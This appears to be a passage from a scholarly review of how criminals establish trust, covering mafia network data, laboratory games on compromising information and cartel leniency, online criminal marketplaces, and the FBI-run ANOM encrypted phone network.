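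A better test would use events that change the value of a secret without changing what the partners think of each other. If the police solve a killing on their own and a court convicts the killer, a partner who knew about it loses his hold on the killer. Their cooperation should then weaken if it depended on that hold, but continue as far as prison allows if it depended on trust. An offer of leniency for old murders would work similarly. So would relocating a member's family under witness protection, which Campana recommends to make relatives less useful as hostages.

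Researchers could also look for people who learned a secret by accident, such as a driver who was present when an argument turned into a shooting. He did not learn it because someone trusted him, so if he later became a closer partner, earlier trust is a less likely explanation. Such cases must be rare, and the wiretap would have to record them. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a shared secret from that of earlier trust more cleanly by deciding who gets compromising information, but their participants are not criminals and the secrets are far less serious than murder.

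### Meetings and calls in the 'Ndrangheta

Later studies have better data on timing. Calderoni, Lerner and Bright (2025), in *The dynamics of criminal collaboration*, examined three police investigations from 2006 to 2011 of the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia from Calabria in southern Italy. The investigations covered about 600 people in Piedmont, 600 in Lombardy and 1,050 in Calabria. The records include the dates of more than 1,500 meetings and 2,500 calls.

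For each event, their model compares the people who took part with other sets of people who could have taken part at that moment, given everything that had happened before. It therefore does not assume that pairs are independent, and it can show whether past contact predicts later contact. The table gives results from the fullest version of the model. A figure of 7.4 means that a set of people who were all related met 7.4 times as often as a similar set of unrelated people.

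| Investigation | Relatives: meetings | Relatives: calls | Same clan: meetings | Same clan: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minotauro (Piedmont) | 7.4 | 9.7 | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Infinito (Lombardy) | 4.4 | 5.4 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| Crimine (Calabria) | 12.6 | 3.7 | 18.9 | 12.2 |

Belonging to the same clan mattered a great deal, and being related had a further effect. People who had met before were more likely to meet again, and people who had spoken by telephone were more likely to speak again.

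Calderoni and colleagues describe kinship as slightly more important for meetings than for calls, but in their fullest models this is true only in Calabria. The other two investigations suggest the opposite. This is mildly reassuring for Campana and Varese, because it gives little support to the worry that telephone data miss family ties.

*Ties to Trust* (Paternoster, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same three investigations, used a version of the shuffling method and separated cooperation within clans from cooperation between them. Kinship mainly helped members of the same clan work together. Between clans, the formal hierarchy mattered more, and leaders acted as intermediaries. A boss's rank may help members of different clans cooperate in the way that kinship helps relatives.

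In all three investigations, two people who had each met the same third person were less likely to meet each other than the rest of the model would predict. This fits poorly with the idea that criminals find partners through mutual acquaintances. Calderoni and colleagues think the 'Ndrangheta keeps its meetings exclusive to control who learns what. The same concern leads a gang in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model to split into cells.

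Calderoni and colleagues considered using joint criminal charges instead of meetings and calls, which would have met the objection that a call is not a crime, but there were too few such charges. Prosecutors charged most defendants only with belonging to a mafia, and the files contained just a few dozen separate offences by two or more people. Calderoni and colleagues compare relying on these offences to studying academic collaboration by counting only co-authored papers.

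The study records who met, when, and how they were related, but not what compromising information they had about each other. Its model therefore treats a past meeting at a murder the same as one at a christening lunch. The most direct way to improve on Campana and Varese's test would be to add a variable for when two people first discussed a violent act.

### Partnerships between gangs in Merseyside

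Campana and Giovannetti (2025), in *The structure of cooperation among organized crime groups*, measured which groups committed crimes together, instead of which individuals did. They used 5,239 crime reports from Merseyside Police, whose area includes Liverpool, from January 2015 to March 2018. The police had assigned 1,211 people to 134 groups. Two groups counted as partners if the police linked members of both to the same crime.

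About 63% of the groups had at least one partner, and none had more than nine. Even among those with partners, only 3.3% of the possible partnerships existed. Groups more involved in drug trafficking cooperated more, which Campana and Giovannetti attribute to the contacts, skills and supply chains the trade needs. Burglary, robbery and theft had no clear effect on cooperation in the fullest model, although the estimate for robbery was nearly as large as the one for cannabis and similar drugs, but less certain. Drug investigations may also be better than burglary investigations at uncovering partnerships, because detectives follow a supply chain from one group to the next.

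Two groups that shared a partner were more likely to cooperate directly, even after controlling for whether they were active in the same area. Campana and Giovannetti suggest that working with a partner's partner reduces risk. This looks like vouching, because a gang that has worked with both groups can tell each about the other.

But part of the pattern may come from how Campana and Giovannetti built their network. If members of three gangs commit one robbery together, converting that crime into pairs produces a triangle of three partnerships, in which every two gangs automatically have a partner in common. Calderoni and colleagues give an extreme case from their own data, a meeting of 79 people that would produce almost 80,000 such triangles. Campana and Giovannetti acknowledge the problem and call for studies that follow partnerships over time. Gangs in Liverpool and clans in Calabria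 may really choose partners differently, but we can't tell from these two studies because their methods differ.

Gangs with more partners also injured more people, after accounting for their size and the kinds of crime they committed. A gang might need violence to win and defend a central position, or gangs that make more deals might have more deals go wrong. The data can't show whether violent gangs also cooperate more easily because they have more incriminating information about each other. The reports don't record which gangs knew about which attacks, and they include only violence that the police already knew about, which gangs would gain little by threatening to reveal.

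## Laboratory experiments on compromising information

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested whether a hold over a partner makes people cooperate. They gave students holds over each other in a game based on their example of the two robbers, which the students played for a few euros.

### The venture game

In the venture game, two players decide at the same time whether to stay out or go ahead. If either stays out, both get 4.50 euros. If both go ahead, a coin toss determines who holds the money. The holder can share it, in which case both get 6.50, or keep it, in which case he gets 8.50 and the other player loses 1 euro.

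Selfish players stay out, as the robbers did, because going ahead gives each of them an even chance of winning 8.50 or losing 1. That averages 3.75, less than the 4.50 they get by staying out, although each would have earned 6.50 from an honest venture.

A player who intends to share should go ahead only if he expects more than 47% of the others who go ahead to share too. A player who intends to cheat needs to expect only 20% to share, because he takes 8.50 whenever he wins the toss. If a third of the people willing to go ahead are honest, only the cheats will want to play.

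### Doves and hawks

In the experiment, 186 students at the University of Bologna played eight rounds, each with a new random partner. Anyone who went ahead had to say in advance whether he would share if he won the toss, so the experimenters learned the losers' intentions too. The computer then labelled the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". The students hadn't known they would be labelled, so they had no reason to change their behaviour. Hawks had chosen to cheat in about 63% of their decisions and doves in about 7%, though some doves had earned the label mainly by staying out.

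In the experiment, being a hawk stands for having committed a crime. To make the label compromising, Gambetta and Przepiorka let some of the students punish it. After a venture, these students could pay 0.50 euros to make a partner known to be a hawk lose 4 euros. They could not punish doves. The other students played without any penalty.

Both groups played nine rounds in which everybody saw their partner's label automatically, and then nine more in which each player chose whether to reveal his own. This produced four conditions. In the last one, partners could punish only the hawks who had chosen to reveal themselves.

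A hawk who cheats and is certain to be penalized ends up with 4.50 euros instead of 8.50. Sharing would have earned him 6.50, and staying out would have left him no worse off than cheating. If the penalty is uncertain, sharing is better as long as the chance of punishment is above one half, because cheating gains him 2 euros and the penalty costs him 4.

Two known hawks could also choose to punish only if the other did. If both chose this option, neither lost anything. If one chose it and the other punished, both lost 4 euros. The option let each hawk threaten to retaliate without punishing first.

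### What hawks did with a hold on each other

The table gives the decisions of hawks who met other known hawks. The remaining hawks stayed out. I calculated the percentages from the regressions in Gambetta and Przepiorka's supplement.

| Condition | Would share | Would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Labels automatic, no penalty | 23% | 59% |
| Labels automatic, penalty | 39% | 34% |
| Labels by choice, no penalty | 10% | 77% |
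| Labels by choice, penalty | 67% | 17% |

When labels were automatic, the penalty made hawks 16 percentage points more likely to share. This is the best estimate of how a hold affects hawks in general, because these hawks had no say in whether their partners learned about them. Among the hawks who went ahead, 28% would have shared without the penalty and 54% with it. Since the threshold was 47%, an honest partner would have lost on average by joining them without the penalty but gained with it.

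A third of hawks still cheated. In the same condition, doves shared with other doves 79% of the time, even though nobody could punish them.

Without a penalty, hawks treated each other no better after they got their labels than they had treated strangers before. This suggests that the improvement did not come from group loyalty, which people often show even when the grouping is arbitrary. Gambetta and Przepiorka also checked whether being called a hawk made people behave like one, and found that students who had just qualified for the label cheated no more afterwards than expected from their earlier record.

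That record predicted behaviour much less well once cheats could be punished. Each additional time a student had chosen to cheat in the first eight rounds predicted 0.88 more decisions to cheat in the next nine without the penalty, but only 0.20 more with it. Some of the drop occurred because hawks stayed out rather than becoming honest, but a partner's type is clearly less useful for predicting his conduct when cheating is punished.

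### When only one partner can be punished

In a venture between a dove and a hawk, only the dove could punish its partner. This is like an organisation that makes novices confess but tells them nothing in return.

This arrangement made doves less afraid to deal with hawks, but it made hawks more afraid to deal with doves. When labels were automatic, the share of doves who refused to deal with a hawk fell from 67% without the penalty to 26% with it, while the share of hawks who refused to deal with a dove rose from 7% to 55%. By my calculation from these figures, a dove and a hawk both agreed to go ahead in about a third of their meetings, with or without the penalty.

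Gambetta and Przepiorka suggest that hawks feared "resentful" doves, who would punish them for their past even if they shared. A hawk who shares with a resentful dove ends up with 2.50, so he should stay out if more than half of doves are resentful. Criminals face the same danger when they confess to honest people, who may report them out of disapproval. A criminal should therefore offer compromising information only to someone he already believes to be a criminal, so this kind of bond cannot replace the earlier tests of whether that person is one.

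### The few who chose to reveal

Hawks who revealed themselves voluntarily, under threat of the penalty, shared with each other 67% of the time, compared with 75% for doves who revealed themselves. The difference is not statistically significant, but this result rests on very little data.

Hawks made roughly 420 decisions in this condition and revealed their label in 22% of them, or about 95. About half of their partners were hawks, and 22% of those revealed themselves, which leaves around a dozen decisions, or six meetings, in which both hawks revealed their label. The published percentages fit a dozen decisions exactly, with eight to share, two to cheat and two to stay out. With so few decisions, the true rate of sharing could easily be as low as 40% or as high as 85%, and a test could not detect a moderate difference from the doves.

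The share of hawks who revealed themselves fell from 44% without the penalty to 22% with it, while about 84% of doves revealed themselves in both conditions. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted that hawks would reveal themselves more often with the penalty, which gave them a reason to, and about as often as doves. They conclude that most of their hawks were "unsophisticated opportunists" who instinctively hid their misdeeds, and that it takes training in game theory or a hard life to see the advantage of revealing them.

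I think the hawks who hid may have been more sensible than this. A hawk who revealed himself had only about a one in nine chance of meeting another hawk who had done the same. In most rounds he would face a dove or someone who had revealed nothing, and he could be punished without being able to punish in return. He could avoid this by staying out, but then he gained nothing by revealing himself. If he hid, he could cheat any partner who took a chance on him, and the partner could not punish him. So hiding made sense as long as most other hawks did it, and even a hawk who understood the advantages of mutual exposure could not get them on his own.

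The hawks who revealed themselves were probably not typical, because those who planned to cheat had a good reason to hide. The ones who came forward may have been mostly those who already intended to share. In that case, revealing the label worked partly as a signal, like the house in Raub's example that only a loyal employee buys. The 67% therefore reflects both the penalty discouraging cheating and the choice keeping out people who wanted to cheat. These students had also just played nine rounds with the penalty, so they had more experience of it than in the earlier condition. Gambetta and Przepiorka did not vary the order of the conditions.

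A burglar choosing a partner doesn't need to know whether confessing makes people honest or honest people are readier to confess, because he can rely on the man who confesses either way. The distinction matters more to researchers, and it matters for predicting what would happen if a gang forced everyone to confess. The gang would lose the benefit of self-selection, so the 39% from the automatic condition would be a better guide than the 67%.

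Raub mentions that posting a hostage could also encourage cooperation because a partner may see it as a kind act and want to return the kindness, even if the hostage is too small to affect his calculations. A hawk who exposes himself to a penalty might earn goodwill in this way, which could explain why hawks who revealed themselves without risking a penalty treated each other so badly.

### Why the hold may not be enough

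Gambetta and Przepiorka also analysed the game mathematically. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which neither could do better by changing only his own. They used a computer program to find the equilibria for two known hawks who can punish each other, and it found 269. In four of these, both players go ahead, share the money and would punish a partner who cheated. In the rest, at least one player stays out.

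The program probably counted many versions of the same outcome, because what the players would have done after a venture makes no difference when somebody stays out. The chance of cooperation is therefore not 4 in 269. In this analysis, a mutual hold makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If each hawk expects the other to stay out, both will stay out, however much evidence they have on each other.

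The four cooperative equilibria also depend on a threat that a selfish player would not carry out. A hawk who has been cheated has lost 1 euro, and punishing the cheat costs him another 0.50. If the cheat has chosen to retaliate, the hawk loses a further 4, for a total loss of 5.50. The option to retaliate was meant to stop hawks from punishing each other without cause, but it also protects a cheat from the partner he has cheated. Such equilibria are not "subgame perfect", meaning that at least one player's plan includes a step he would not want to take when the time came.

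Cooperation can survive if more than half of the hawks are vengeful, meaning that they will pay to punish cheats and nobody else. The proportion must be this high because cheating is profitable unless the chance of punishment exceeds one half. The other hawks then share because they fear meeting a vengeful one.

In the model of fairness that Gambetta and Przepiorka use, a dove shares because he dislikes being much richer than his partner. The same dislike of inequality would lead him to spend 0.50 on punishing a cheat, because this narrows the gap between them from 9.50 to 6. Anyone fair-minded enough to share would also punish. So the model predicts that an honest man's threat will be more credible than a crook's. This is a problem for criminals, who mostly have to deal with crooks.

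### Experiments with hostages

The threat is simpler if a cheat automatically loses his hostage, as in Raub's game. Cooperation there doesn't require anyone to be vengeful, and the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) tested predictions from a model of this kind in several experiments. The results supported subgame perfect equilibrium as a description of real behaviour. They also supported maximin, a more cautious rule under which a player chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A player following maximin in the venture game would stay out, with or without the penalty, because only staying out rules out a loss. Together, the findings suggest that people will post hostages when the consequences are certain but may be reluctant to rely on a partner's willingness to take revenge.

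A companion article, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players are tempted to cheat but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. This is closer to a criminal partnership than a game in which only one player can cheat, because each partner needs a hold on the other. The article sets out the conditions under which posting a hostage should promote cooperation, and reports several experiments on whether people behave as the theory predicts.

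Raub and Keren were also interested in real customs, such as drinking wine from the same glass, or holding gang meetings in places so public that neither side could massacre the other and escape. These customs work immediately and don't depend on a third party, whereas compromising information is useless against people whom no authority will punish. Such people may have to go back to human hostages. Gambetta and Przepiorka quote a Calabrian mafioso who testified in 1992 that Colombian cocaine suppliers sent family members to Europe as guarantees, and that the Calabrians sent hostages to Colombia. Each group could presumably protect its members from the police at home, so evidence of their crimes would have been of little use to the other group.

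### Cartels that inform on themselves

In the Bologna experiment, punishing a partner cost the punisher an eighth of the damage it did, but criminals who go to the police may suffer as much as the people they denounce. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) studied this situation in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, with 256 students in Rome playing firms that could illegally agree on prices.

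Each student in a pair chose a price from 0 to 12. If they competed, the price should have settled at 3, which earned each 100 points a round. If both charged 9, they earned 180 each. But if one secretly cut his price to 7, he earned 296 and the other earned 20. After each round there was an 85% chance that the pair would play again. Before setting prices, they could spend 30 seconds agreeing on a price. The agreement was not binding, and making it exposed both to a fine.

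Each student could report the cartel either right after choosing his price, before his partner could see it, or after both prices became known. In the traditional regime, both partners paid the full fine if either reported, so reporting was useful only for revenge. In the leniency regime, a student paid nothing if only he reported.

The table shows how often students who were not already in a cartel tried to form one. I calculated most of the figures from the differences that Bigoni and colleagues report.

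| Fine in points | Chance that the authority finds the cartel | Traditional regime | Leniency regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 59% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 54% | 28% |

When there was no law against cartels, students tried to form one just under 78% of the time, so every policy in the table deterred some of them. A variant of the first row shows the effect of compromising information. It kept the traditional regime's fine of 200 and 10% risk, but students could not report each other, and attempts fell from 59% to 32%. Being able to inform on a partner therefore nearly doubled the rate of attempts to break the law, even though the informer was fined too.

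Bigoni and colleagues think the students saw reporting as a credible way to punish cheats when the fine was small. After a partner had undercut them, 12 of 61 victims reported the cartel when the fine was 200, but only 1 of 37 did so when the fine was 1,000 and the authority had a 2% chance of finding the cartel. A victim could lose at most 160 points by being undercut, so a fine of 1,000 was a high price for revenge. Even so, 8 of 64 victims reported when the fine was 1,000 and the authority never found cartels by itself, although nobody would have been fined if they had kept quiet.

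The threat seems to have made students more willing to enter agreements than to keep them. Even with the small fine, they undercut an agreed price 211 times. A one in five chance of losing 200 points did not outweigh the 116 points gained by undercutting, although students may have expected punishment to be more common than it was, and a cheat also risked losing future profits.

Leniency made students who undercut a partner far more likely to report the cartel at the same time. Only about one in 500 did so under the traditional regime, compared with between 54% and 100% under leniency, depending on the fine and the risk of discovery. A cheat who was the only one to report kept his extra profit and left his partner to pay the fine. But 64% of the reports made at this first opportunity came from both partners at once, so each paid half the fine. Leniency can sustain bargains in Buccirossi and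 Spagnolo's model, where the state confiscates a cheat's gains, but it did not do so in the Rome experiment, where cheats kept them.

Bigoni and colleagues also calculate how much trust a cartel needs, meaning how likely a partner must be to keep his word before it makes sense to keep yours. If the agreed price is 9, a cheat cuts it to 7, the fine is 1,000 and the authority never investigates, their formula gives about 31% under the traditional regime and 66% under leniency. Leniency requires more trust because a partner who undercuts you might also have you fined. This is probably why it cut attempts to form a cartel from 54% to 28% when the authority itself posed no risk.

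The theory doesn't explain why attempts in the traditional regime fell from almost 78% to 54% when the authority imposed a fine but never looked for cartels. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that students avoided cartels partly because the instructions called them illegal. A larger weakness is that each of the eight sets of rules was tested in only one session of 32 students. The statistical tests allow for differences between students and between pairs, but if one group happened to be unusually suspicious, that would look like an effect of the rules.

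*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper from the same project, found that fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices they charged. It attributes this to students using the fines to punish each other. In the later data, average prices after an agreement likewise rose, from 4.9 with no law to between 5.7 and 6.8 under the traditional regime. But, as with the hawks who revealed themselves, selection could explain the higher prices, since the students who formed a cartel despite the risk of a fine may have been those most determined to make it work.

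### Students and prisoners

Researchers can also recruit real offenders. *The prisoner's dilemma, in real life*, a blog post based on a Business Insider article, describes what it calls the first test of the prisoner's dilemma on actual prisoners. The participants were women in a German prison, and they cooperated more often than students did when both players chose at the same time. This makes it harder to argue that students cooperate because they are nicer than criminals, and that their behavior therefore tells us nothing about the underworld. But prisoners who share a building may have reasons to be kind to each other, and the game did not let players use evidence of past crimes against each other.

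The students in Bologna were in some ways a poor substitute for criminals. They risked losing 4 euros, not ten years in prison, and people who see why a small risk is worth taking may panic at a large one. Gambetta and Przepiorka argue, however, that criminals who badly need trust should be quicker than students to see the use of a shared secret. The experiment can't show which effect is larger. Students may be better stand-ins for petty offenders, such as tax evaders, embezzlers and teenagers who take drugs. According to Gambetta and Przepiorka, these offenders particularly favour shared secrets because they spare them from dealing with violent people.

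The game also removed several difficulties that criminals face. The computer assigned the labels, so no dove could pose as a hawk and nobody had to doubt a confession. The penalty followed automatically once a partner asked for it, whereas a tip to the police may not lead to punishment. The penalty was also available for only one round, so nobody could keep the evidence for later blackmail. The experiment shows that this kind of hold can change how people treat a partner whose type they know, but not how often criminals manage to get such a hold or how well it works when the evidence may be false and the police slow.

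Gambetta and Przepiorka collected their data in February and March 2016 and later deposited the data in a public archive as *Replication files* (2023), so other researchers can check the calculations. But the most striking result rests on a dozen decisions, and rerunning the regressions won't add more. A better test would recruit several times as many hawks and let them talk before deciding whether to reveal themselves, as criminals can.

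A follow-up experiment could also let players deliberately do something punishable to gain a partner's trust, as Schelling's prisoner does when he has nothing to confess. Gambetta and Przepiorka left this out and tested only what happens when people already have a bad record, which is either revealed automatically or disclosed by choice. A recruit who commits a crime in front of a gang has to decide whether to create the evidence at all, before he knows whether the gang will keep its side of the bargain.

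## Online markets and encrypted phone networks

People who trade stolen data or drugs online see only a partner's nickname, which may belong to a thief, a police officer or several people sharing a password. No computer labels their partners for them, as one did for the students in Bologna.

Criminals who meet online can't see each other's tattoos. A partner can't use his prison record to prove himself without giving his real name, which is what he most wants to hide. Compromising information is also a much weaker threat, because the police can do little with a confession from someone known only by a nickname. Distance rules out most violence. A hacker in Romania, for example, can't easily beat up a customer in Brazil whose name he doesn't know.

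Online nicknames are also easy to replace. A Bonanno associate who robbed his partners had to leave New York or face them, but someone who steals $500 under one nickname can return the same afternoon under another. Punishing a nickname is therefore useless unless nicknames are hard to replace.

Anonymity lets criminals take more chances on strangers, because an undercover officer who deals with them online may learn only a nickname. Lusthaus (2018) points out in *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?* that collaboration among cybercriminals is common, although anonymity makes it harder to judge partners and enforce agreements.

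### Markets full of cheats

The public chat channels where people offered stolen card numbers in the 2000s gave traders almost no protection, since anyone could join by choosing a username. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, Franklin, Paxson and colleagues analysed seven months of logs from one such market and saw an economy mature enough to steal millions of dollars. The Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio disagreed in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, pointing out that the studies of these channels had recorded advertisements but not one confirmed sale.

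They argued that the channels were a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, so sellers of good products leave and average quality falls. On the channels, the worst sellers were "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing. Even a genuine card number might be nearly worthless, because the seller could have sold it to ten other people.

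Herley and Florêncio estimated how much money went to rippers, the sellers who cheat their buyers. If thieves could steal $350 with an average card but banks stopped 90% of the fraud, each genuine card would yield $35. Buyers who paid $3.50 per card and wanted to double their money would need an average return of $7, so one card in five would have to be genuine. For every 1,000 cards, buyers would then pay $2,800 to rippers and $700 to sellers of genuine cards.

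The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about banks. The same reasoning would give a 60% share of rippers if banks stopped 95% of the fraud, and zero if they stopped 98%. Low prices alone therefore can't show how common cheating was. Some direct evidence comes from Franklin and colleagues' logs, in which 22% of the card numbers failed a simple arithmetic check that every real number passes. The channel also offered commands for checking whether a card was valid, but they didn't work as advertised, and the administrator may have used them to collect other people's cards.

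Herley and Florêncio concluded that successful criminals find a few reliable partners and stop using open channels, which leaves those channels to newcomers and the people who cheat them. If so, a market that controls who gets in should have less cheating.

### Sponsors

Darkode, an English-language forum for hackers, admitted only people invited by an existing member. Newcomers then introduced themselves and explained what skills or products they could offer. Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017), in *Darkode*, studied a leaked database of 4,788 discussion threads, in which 344 people applied for membership.

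This makes it hard for a ripper to return under a new name, because he needs a new sponsor and a new history each time other members expose him. *Exploring the factors associated with rejection from a closed cybercrime community* finds that Darkode's admission decisions depended on how applicants appeared to have engaged with other hackers and the market. A ripper can invent a past, but members may know the people he claims to have worked with.

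Even so, Dupont and colleagues found that Darkode members often suspected and accused one another, and that even successful hackers struggled to make money from selling malicious software and stolen data. This fits poorly with Herley and Florêncio's division between a lawless lower tier and a trusting upper one, although Darkode may have been too large to be the kind of alliance they meant.

A sponsor also risks less online than in the mafia, because he can lose little more than his account. If he values the account at 200 and would gain 10 from a newcomer, he can accept a 1 in 20 chance that the newcomer is an agent, five times the risk the mafia voucher in the earlier example could accept.

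Online, police can infiltrate a market by taking over a trusted member's account, an option they don't have on the street. In 2013 an American agent, Jared Der-Yeghiayan, took over the account of a staff member on Silk Road, the first large online drug market. He worked under the founder for about two months, drawing a salary, and nobody noticed. When the US Justice Department announced the closure of the Darkode forum in July 2015, it credited FBI infiltration.

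### Samples and deposits

A seller of stolen data can show he has some by giving away a few card numbers or bank logins. A real thief with thousands of cards loses almost nothing by this, whereas a ripper, who cheats buyers, has to get hold of working cards first. But the ripper needs only a few, and he may be able to copy another seller's samples. Screenshots are weaker evidence. Herley and Florêncio mention a seller who displayed a bank balance of $21,431.18, which anyone could have typed into the image.

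Sample card numbers do little to expose police posing as sellers, because a bank can give an officer real numbers and monitor their use so that no customer has to lose money. Samples also don't guarantee the seller's later conduct, since ten good cards don't show whether the next thousand will work or how many other buyers will receive them.

A deposit gives a seller a reason to be honest, because the forum's administrators hold the money and can use it to compensate a customer he cheats. In 2020 REvil, a ransomware gang, deposited bitcoin worth about $1 million on a Russian-language forum while it was recruiting affiliates. Ransomware locks a victim's files until he pays. Affiliates are hackers who carry out the attacks with a gang's software, and they had to trust REvil to pay them their share of the ransom.

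A deposit separates honest sellers from cheats better than an entry fee does. Every seller loses the fee, but an honest seller gets his deposit back, so the deposit meets the condition for a useful signal without costing him much. But it protects customers only up to its amount. A seller with a $5,000 deposit can take ten payments of $1,000 on the same day and disappear, gaining $5,000 even after losing the deposit. An undercover officer with a large enough budget can also post a deposit, and he too may get it back.

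### Payment held by a third party

Drug markets also borrowed escrow from lawful commerce. In the system Andrei (2023) describes, the buyer pays the market, which releases the money to the seller only after the buyer confirms delivery. A ripper who sends nothing therefore earns nothing, however many names he uses. He can still send poor-quality drugs and hope the buyer doesn't complain, and a dishonest buyer can claim that a parcel never arrived. The market's staff therefore have to judge disputes without seeing the goods.

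Buyers seem to value escrow even when sellers have excellent reputations. In *The Limits of Reputation Signaling in Adversely Selected Markets*, a student paper on cocaine sales, Chun (2019) found that almost every seller on the site Dream Market had high ratings, yet prices differed between sales with and without escrow. The difference may also reflect other things, such as how long sellers wait for their money.

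Escrow moves the risk from thousands of sellers to one administrator, who holds everybody's money. In February 2014 the administrator of Silk Road 2.0, a successor to the original site, announced that thieves had emptied its escrow accounts of about $2.7 million, according to Wikipedia's *Silk Road (marketplace)*. The site used its commissions to refund the victims, and by 8 April it had fully repaid half of them. Repaying them made sense if the administrators expected to earn more by staying in business.

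Bitcoin can make it harder for a market's administrator to steal a buyer's payment. The buyer, seller and market each hold one of three digital keys, and any two of the keys can release the money. The market steps in only when the buyer and seller disagree. The administrator can't take the money alone, but he can still conspire with a seller against a buyer. Many users find the procedure difficult and let the market hold the money instead.

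Neither version keeps the police out. An officer can buy drugs through escrow as easily as anyone else, and if the police control the market, they can see from its records who traded with whom.

### Ratings

Buyers also rate sellers, as they do on eBay. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports that 97.8% of 184,804 ratings on Silk Road were positive and 1.4% were negative. These ratings don't fit a market where 80% of sellers are cheats, but unhappy customers may not have left ratings, and some ratings may have been false.

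A good rating can keep a seller honest if it is worth more to him than he could gain by cheating. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, found that sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold faster than those with poor ratings or none. Their data came from Silk Road, according to Ruiter (2019) in *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs*. The finding suggests that buyers rewarded reputation even though no court would enforce a sale. But well-rated sellers may also have had better drugs or faster delivery, which would raise their prices even if buyers ignored ratings.

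*Dealing with Uncertainty* avoids part of this problem by studying sellers who had to start again on a different market without their old ratings. Their prices fell by up to 9%, with the largest fall after seven to nine weeks, and recovered after 12 or 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller needs to earn a high rating. A rating one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical seller and a good one) raised prices by 12%.

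The average seller lost $4,800 in revenue by starting again under a new name, which is a rough measure of how strongly ratings discourage cheating. A seller holding $2,000 in advance payments would lose more than he gained by keeping the money and starting again, while one holding $10,000 would profit. Escrow helps by limiting how much a seller holds at once. The real penalty is probably larger, since a new seller may also sell less, but it should be smaller for anyone who plans to retire.

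Ratings are also cheap to fake. If a market charges 5% commission, a seller who places 100 orders of $50 with himself through invented customers pays $250 for 100 perfect reviews. Some sellers do this, but ratings are still useful. Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, followed eight markets between 2011 and 2023 and found that even these crude scores helped to identify potentially dishonest sellers.

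Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020) note in *Reputation transferability across contexts* that these markets rarely last longer than a year, so sellers need to carry their reputations with them. Many use a pair of digital keys. A seller publishes one key and keeps the other secret, and only the holder of the secret key can sign messages that match the published one, so an impostor who copies the seller's nickname can't forge his signature. This lets an online seller protect his name without the violence that gangs need to protect their emblems. However, the signature proves only that the same key is in use, and an arrested seller can hand his key to the police.

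Police exploited this movement between markets in July 2017. Chua (2021) describes how the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, on 4 July and Dutch police closed Hansa, the second largest, 16 days later. By then the Dutch police had been secretly running Hansa for about a month, so sellers who moved there from AlphaBay were joining a site the police controlled. Even so, the European Union's drugs agency found that total trade did not appear to have fallen.

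### Lists of cheats

Many chat channels and forums publish the names of rippers. A ripper who can change his nickname loses nothing by being listed, so a list works only when joining is hard or reputations take time to build. *An analysis of underground forums* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) examined how people gained and lost trust on six forums whose records had leaked. Moderators banned people for holding duplicate accounts as well as for cheating, which makes sense because a cheat exposed under one account can keep trading under another.

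Dupont and Lusthaus (2021), in *Countering distrust in illicit online networks*, studied a section of Darkode where members, though already vetted, could report bad behaviour.

Accusations are also easy to make. Franklin and colleagues noticed that rippers gain by slandering honest sellers, since this drives competitors away and makes the rippers' own lack of reputation less conspicuous. When false accusations are common, people also ignore true ones. In 2006 the hacker Max Butler broke into DarkMarket, a rival to his own forum for card thieves, and found that one of its administrators, "Master Splyntr", had logged in from an office in Pittsburgh used by the FBI. Butler published this, but many members dismissed it as an attack by a competitor. Master Splyntr was in fact the FBI agent Keith Mularski, who kept helping to run DarkMarket until the FBI closed it in 2008. An anti-spam organisation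 had helped him by listing his invented character among the world's worst spammers, which gave criminals a public record to check.

### ANOM

ANOM was an encrypted phone service that criminals recommended to each other between 2018 and 2021. The FBI was secretly running it.

Earlier companies had sold modified phones, usually without a working microphone or camera, that could exchange encrypted messages only with other phones on the same network. In March 2018 American authorities charged the head of one such company, Phantom Secure. According to an FBI affidavit, a man who had distributed its phones was developing a replacement, and he offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI paid him $120,000 plus expenses. The FBI and Australian police worked with him to build in a master key that was attached to every message and let them decrypt and store a copy.

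The informant began in October 2018 with three former Phantom Secure distributors who had connections to Australian organised crime, and supplied about 50 phones for a trial. Australian police read the messages and found that everyone in the trial was using the phones for crime. After that, the network spread largely by recommendation, and customers had to know another criminal to get a phone. Australian police called the best-connected promoters "criminal influencers" because other criminals trusted the phone on their word.

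Police also removed ANOM's competitors. French and Dutch police broke into one rival, EncroChat, in 2020, and in March 2021 American prosecutors charged the head of another, Sky Global. ANOM then grew from about 3,000 active users to about 9,000 in three months.

When the police revealed the operation on 8 June 2021, Europol reported 27 million messages and more than 12,000 phones, used by over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries. Police had arrested more than 800 people and seized over eight tonnes of cocaine and more than $48 million. American prosecutors charged 17 people with distributing or administering the phones.

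People who recommended ANOM had a lot to lose, since many used it for their own deals. They were probably right about what they could observe: the person selling the phone was a real criminal, messages arrived, and nobody they knew had gone to prison because of it. But they could not check whether anyone else received copies of their messages, because a phone with a master key looks and behaves just like one without.

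The absence of arrests was also weak evidence that the network was honest, because police running it could put off most arrests that users might trace to it. Police did use messages to seize some drugs during the operation, but a trafficker who loses a shipment can usually think of several people who might have informed on him.

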